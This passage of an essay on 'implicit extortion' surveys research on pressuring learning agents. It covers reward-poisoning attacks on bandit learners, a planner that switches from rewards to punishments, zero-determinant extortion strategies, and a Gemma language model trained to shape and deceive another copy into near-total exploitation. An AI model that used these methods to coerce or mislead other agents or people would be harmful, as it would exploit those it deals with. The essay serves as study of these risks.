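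Undercutting for a single round lost money in 92% of these pairs. But the best plan over several rounds, against the same partner with its strategy fixed, would have raised an agent's profit by 17.5% on average. The agents kept prices high because they had stopped trying anything else, much like a target that keeps complying after the manipulator has left.

Some learned retaliation is probably real. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a different learning algorithm and found that learned punishments made a one-round deviation unprofitable in 36% of simulations. Frick concludes that high prices in those runs were mutual best responses. The one-round result alone would not establish this, since most of the pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied also passed that check.

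All these researchers could examine the agents directly, and some could replay the same moment with and without a price cut, but a company that suspects a smear campaign can't do either.

### How much it matters

Christiano did not think implicit extortion was an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. He saw it as another kind of conflict, which diverts resources from other problems but should "wash out in the long run". Every agent can use it, so it doesn't seem to shift influence from some agents to others, whereas misaligned AI shifts influence from human values to whatever the AI pursues. He would define alignment narrowly enough that an aligned system can fall victim to implicit extortion, just as it can lose at chess. He still thought the problem was worth understanding, because an aligned agent under this pressure may end up serving the wrong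 preferences.

The claim about influence is weaker than it looks, because even if every agent can practise extortion, some are much easier to extort than others. On Christiano's own account, RL agents are among the easiest, so they are likely to lose money and influence.

The commenter who pointed out that manipulators must also plan for the long term made a related objection. If RL agents can't plan that far ahead and are the only kind we can build, short-term values gain at the expense of long-term ones. Worse, people might be able to align only RL-like agents, while unaligned systems can be built in other ways and do plan ahead, in which case influence would shift towards the unaligned systems. The commenter thought it too early to say that the problem would cancel out.

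Christiano at first replied that such a shift was possible but had little to do with implicit extortion in particular. He then granted that implicit extortion could affect long-term values by changing which skills matter or which types of AI are most economically valuable. His best guess was that this effect would be good, because RL systems seem relatively hard to align and extortion puts them at a disadvantage. He worried more about the direct harm, because new opportunities for conflict probably make it harder to solve problems like alignment. He also agreed to replace "should wash out" with "doesn't seem to have a big effect".

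So he and the commenter disagreed mainly about which systems will be easier to align, and a theory of extortion can't settle that. If the systems that plan furthest ahead are the hardest to align, the commenter's worry is still valid.

Shah wasn't sure that anyone needs to solve implicit extortion to get good outcomes from AI, because he thought it required very capable, well-hidden adversaries that may never exist. The pricing experiments suggest that hiding may take less skill than his argument implies, at least in markets, where deliberate punishment can look like ordinary competition.

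## What happens when learning agents are put under pressure

In 2018, the year of Christiano's post, two groups of researchers published results that bear on his argument, though neither set out to study extortion. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) examines how little a manipulator needs to interfere to control a learner. The learners it studies are multi-armed bandits, which choose repeatedly among several options without knowing each option's average reward. Websites use them to choose news stories and advertisements.

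In this set-up, an attacker sees each choice the learner makes and the reward it earned, and can change the reward before the learner receives it. To steer the learner towards one option, she leaves that option's rewards alone. When the learner picks any other option, she lowers the reward just enough to keep that option's running average below the favoured option's, with a margin to allow for chance.

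The learner then picks her option whenever it isn't exploring, so she has to intervene only when it explores. If the exploration rate shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds so far, the expected number of exploratory choices grows with the logarithm of time, and Jun and colleagues proved that the attacker's total intervention does too. In a simulation with two options, the learner picked the worse one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, and in only 6 rounds without it. If the attack went on for a hundred times as long, the learner would pick the better option only two or three more times on average.

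If the attacker instead raised the rewards of her favoured option, she would have to do so in almost every round, and the total she added would grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Christiano's manipulator switches from rewards to punishments for the same reason.

The attacker in this study falsifies the learner's rewards without harming anything in the world. The learner can't tell these false rewards from real punishments, so the result about costs applies to real punishments too. The learner's owner might be able to detect the falsification by checking the rewards against their source, whereas after a real cyberattack the same check would only confirm the damage.

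### A planner that rewards, then punishes

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, trained a "planning agent" to make two learners cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects. In their version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, and without the planning agent, the learners almost never cooperated.

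After seeing the players' moves, the planner could raise or lower each player's payoff by up to 3 points. It calculated how the learners would adjust their behaviour next and set the incentives to push them towards a higher joint total. After 4,000 games, both players cooperated 98.7% of the time.

The planner began by rewarding cooperation. Once cooperation was common, punishing defection required fewer incentives than rewarding cooperation, so the planner switched. As defections became rare, the incentives it handed out fell towards zero. The planner learned this sequence because the researchers had attached a small penalty to using incentives; they had not prescribed the sequence itself.

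The learners' cooperation depended on the planner. When the researchers turned it off and ran another 4,000 games, mutual cooperation fell to 0.48%. These learners adjusted their behaviour using exact expected payoffs, so they could detect that defecting had become profitable without trial and error. When the researchers replaced the exact payoffs with estimates from sampled play, the planner achieved only 61.3% mutual cooperation and spent about four times as much per round. Control may therefore cost more in practice than the main result suggests.

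Baumann's blog post *Mechanism design for AI* described the planner as a simple version of "policing AIs" that would stop other agents from doing harm. A commenter replied that the planner was practising implicit extortion and even followed the order of rewards and punishments in Christiano's post. The commenter argued that anyone who could make a learner cooperate this way could just as easily make it hand over "protection" money every day. They expected agents that succeed in the real world to have some resistance to this, either built in or provided by law.

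By Christiano's reputation test, the planner is not an extorter as long as it only enforces cooperation. The two learners end up with 3 points each instead of 1, so they benefit from the planner being able to influence them. If the planner demanded protection money, they would be better off with a reputation for refusing. The commenter thought the hard part was getting society to agree that a planner may use coercion, and that the result would then be best described as a law against defection. Another commenter doubted that such policing would work among agents anywhere near human level, because the police would have to know the right thing to do and the agents would have to be unable to get around them.

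### Extortion from inside the game

Baumann's planner could change the payoffs, but a player who can only cooperate or defect can also practise a kind of extortion if the game is repeated. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* recounts Press and Dyson's discovery that a player who looks only at the previous round can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. An extorter uses this to keep its surplus over the mutual-defection payoff at a fixed multiple of its opponent's surplus. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* extends the idea to larger groups and finds that extortion becomes harder to enforce as the number of players grows.

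Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection pays 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An extorter that wants three times its opponent's surplus can use the following rule:

- After both players cooperated, cooperate with probability 11/13.
- After only the extorter cooperated, cooperate with probability 1/2.
- After only the opponent cooperated, cooperate with probability 7/26.
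- After both players defected, defect.

Against an opponent that always cooperates, the extorter defects in 4 rounds out of 11 on average. The opponent earns 21/11 (about 1.91) per round and the extorter earns 41/11 (about 3.73), which are 10/11 and 30/11 more than the 1 per round an opponent gets by always defecting. A learner that tries to raise its own payoff will therefore move towards full cooperation, even though most of the benefit goes to the extorter.

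This is much like implicit extortion, since the extorter announces nothing and complying is the opponent's best reply. But the strategy is closer to driving a hard bargain over a shared gain than to launching a cyberattack. The extorter applies pressure by withholding cooperation, and in any single round it earns more by defecting than by cooperating. Christiano's manipulator pays $500 for each punishment, whereas this extorter gives up only the later cooperation that its defection discourages. Its opponent also does better than against someone who never cooperates, though worse than with a fair partner, with whom it would earn 3 points a round.

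### How people respond

An opponent can punish this kind of extorter quite efficiently, because with a multiple of three, the extorter loses three points for every point the opponent gives up by refusing to cooperate. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested whether people would do this by matching them with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extorters outscored every human opponent but earned less than the generous co-players. People refused to cooperate fully with the extorters, which lowered their own scores but lowered the extorters' scores more. So the vindictiveness that Christiano saw as a human defence did make extortion a worse strategy than generosity.

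That defence can fail. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs, and extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were facing a computer. Once they had learned how the game went, they cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones. Perhaps they saw little point in punishing a machine and adapted to it instead. But the length of the game also mattered, so knowing about the computer is not the whole explanation.

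Unequal power also helps extorters. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could have a partner replaced, and 13 of the 29 players with this power became extorters. The extorters averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while the powerful players who did not extort and their partners both averaged 22.1. The extorters' partners still cooperated at least as often as the partners of those who did not extort.

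Punishment may fail to change an extorter's behaviour even when it hurts. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players could earn a €10 bonus for outdoing their partners. The partners of extortionate players often defected at their own expense, but the extorters did not become more cooperative in the last 19 of the 49 rounds. The extorters earned less from the game itself than generous players did, and came out ahead only because of the bonus. A manipulator with outside reasons to continue could likewise outlast a target that refuses to give in.

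People also try extortion without any such bonus. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that extortion succeeded only in games where it could be part of a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In other games, attempts at extortion made cooperation break down.

### One language model shaping another

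In AI research, opponent shaping means acting to steer how another agent learns. Early methods required the shaper to know the other agent's learning rule. Later methods let the shaper discover what works by playing through many of the other agent's updates. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted the later approach to language models. In its experiments, two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma by answering with a single letter.

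When both copies were ordinary learners, they ended up defecting and each earned 1 point per round. The researchers then turned one of them into a shaper. Its opponent still updated after every 20-round episode, but the shaper updated only after five episodes, using its total reward from all of them. The shaper's prompt also contained a running count of past outcomes, which it could use to detect changes in the opponent's behaviour. After training, the shaper averaged 3.96 points per round and its opponent 0.10. An ordinary learner given a summary of the episode so far did not achieve this, so the extra information was not enough by itself.

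Both models cooperated often at the start. The shaper then sharply reduced its cooperation, held it for a while at a level that kept its opponent cooperating, and finally lowered it slowly until it was taking nearly everything. Opponents that began with a stronger tendency to defect had to be encouraged for longer, but they ended up only slightly better off. The opponent that started out least cooperative got 0.07 points per round, compared with 0.01 for the one that started out most cooperative.

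This result is more extreme than extortion should produce. The opponent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 point per round by always defecting. Christiano's target pays because it has correctly learned that refusing leaves it worse off, but this opponent kept cooperating when that was close to the worst thing it could do. The shaper had misled it during learning. The opponent may have learned to cooperate while cooperation was still rewarded, and later defected too rarely to discover that this had changed. Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test this explanation.

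Their results for the game of Chicken match implicit extortion better. Each player either swerves or goes straight. A player who goes straight scores well if the other swerves, but if neither swerves, both score terribly. Two ordinary learners always settled into one swerving and the other going straight. Which one swerved varied from run to run, so each averaged 2 points. The shaper stopped swerving early in training and its opponent yielded every time, so the shaper averaged 2.98 points and the opponent 1.01. If the opponent failed to yield, both were harmed, as with Christiano's destructive action, and yielding really was the opponent's best reply.

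The same method could also help the other player. When the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that it gained most from mutual cooperation, both models learned to cooperate and the ordinary learner earned 2.86 points per round instead of 1. But they tested only one small model, which could not discuss or negotiate its moves. Larger models that can discuss or negotiate might be harder to shape, or better at shaping others.

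### Agents that adapt during a game

The opponent in that experiment kept updating its weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Many deployed language models have fixed weights but still adapt to earlier parts of a conversation, which is called in-context learning. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied whether this kind of adaptation also leaves an agent open to extortion. It used small neural networks that played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma and could remember earlier moves. In each round, both players got 1 point if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1.

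The researchers first trained an agent against a wide range of fixed strategies. Each strategy had its own random probabilities of cooperating on the first move and after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent wasn't told which strategy it was facing, so it learned to work this out during the game and switch to the best reply. They then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting its readiness to adapt, and so got more cooperation than it gave.

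How much the extorter earned depended on the training method. One method, introduced in the paper, trains a network to predict how the game will continue and favours moves that lead to higher predicted rewards. An extorter trained this way earned about 0.9 points per round, slightly less than each player gets from steady mutual cooperation, so it took the larger share of a smaller total. An extorter trained with a standard RL method earned about 1.25. It could earn at most 1.5 from a victim that always cooperates without leaving that victim worse off than if the victim always defected. Weis and colleagues noted that the 1.25 result came from an irregular pattern of play, which suggested a complex strategy tailored to that opponent, while the 0.9 result looked more like ordinary extortion.

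These results bear on the objection that RL agents plan too little to practise extortion. They suggest that an RL agent may not need especially long foresight if its target adapts more quickly than it does. The extorters in this experiment were also RL agents, and those trained with the prediction-based method looked only 15 rounds ahead when choosing a move. They could still learn extortion because their target adapted within a single game, so they soon benefited from putting pressure on it. The language-model shaper had a similar advantage, because it learned from five episodes at a time while its opponent updated after each one.

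Weis and colleagues next took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, first within a game and then across games as training changed their weights. Agents trained with the prediction-based method came to cooperate. Those trained with the standard method also became more cooperative at first, but some pairs later began defecting against each other, which the researchers attributed to unstable training.

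In the main experiment, the agents developed these abilities together. They played half their games against another learning agent and half against random fixed strategies, without being told which type of opponent they faced. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both training methods, and the researchers checked this result over ten runs.

They then removed parts of this set-up to see which ones mattered. In one test, they told agents at the start of each game which fixed strategy they faced, or that they were facing another learner. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies from training. Both times the learning agents ended up defecting against each other. The researchers argue that agents no longer needed to adapt during a game, so opponents had nothing to exploit and no reason to learn extortion. But telling agents whom they faced also let them treat learners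 differently from fixed strategies, so that test alone does not show that extortion produced the cooperation. The separate experiments with frozen and paired extorters are better evidence for that.

Mutual extortion had a good outcome here because each player pressed for something that benefited both when both complied. If two manipulators each demanded $100 from the other, complying would only move the same money back and forth. The frozen agent, which couldn't learn to pressure its opponent, remained exploited.

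A commenter on *Implicit extortion* proposed a more direct test, in which the manipulator has no cooperation to withhold. In a simple simulated world, the manipulator could take 100 points away from both agents, and the target could give the manipulator 100 points by giving up 10 of its own. The manipulator would lose as many points from each punishment as it gained from each act of compliance, so it would gain overall whenever the target complied more often than it refused. The commenter suggested running existing RL algorithms in this world to see when the manipulator succeeds and when the target learns to defend itself.
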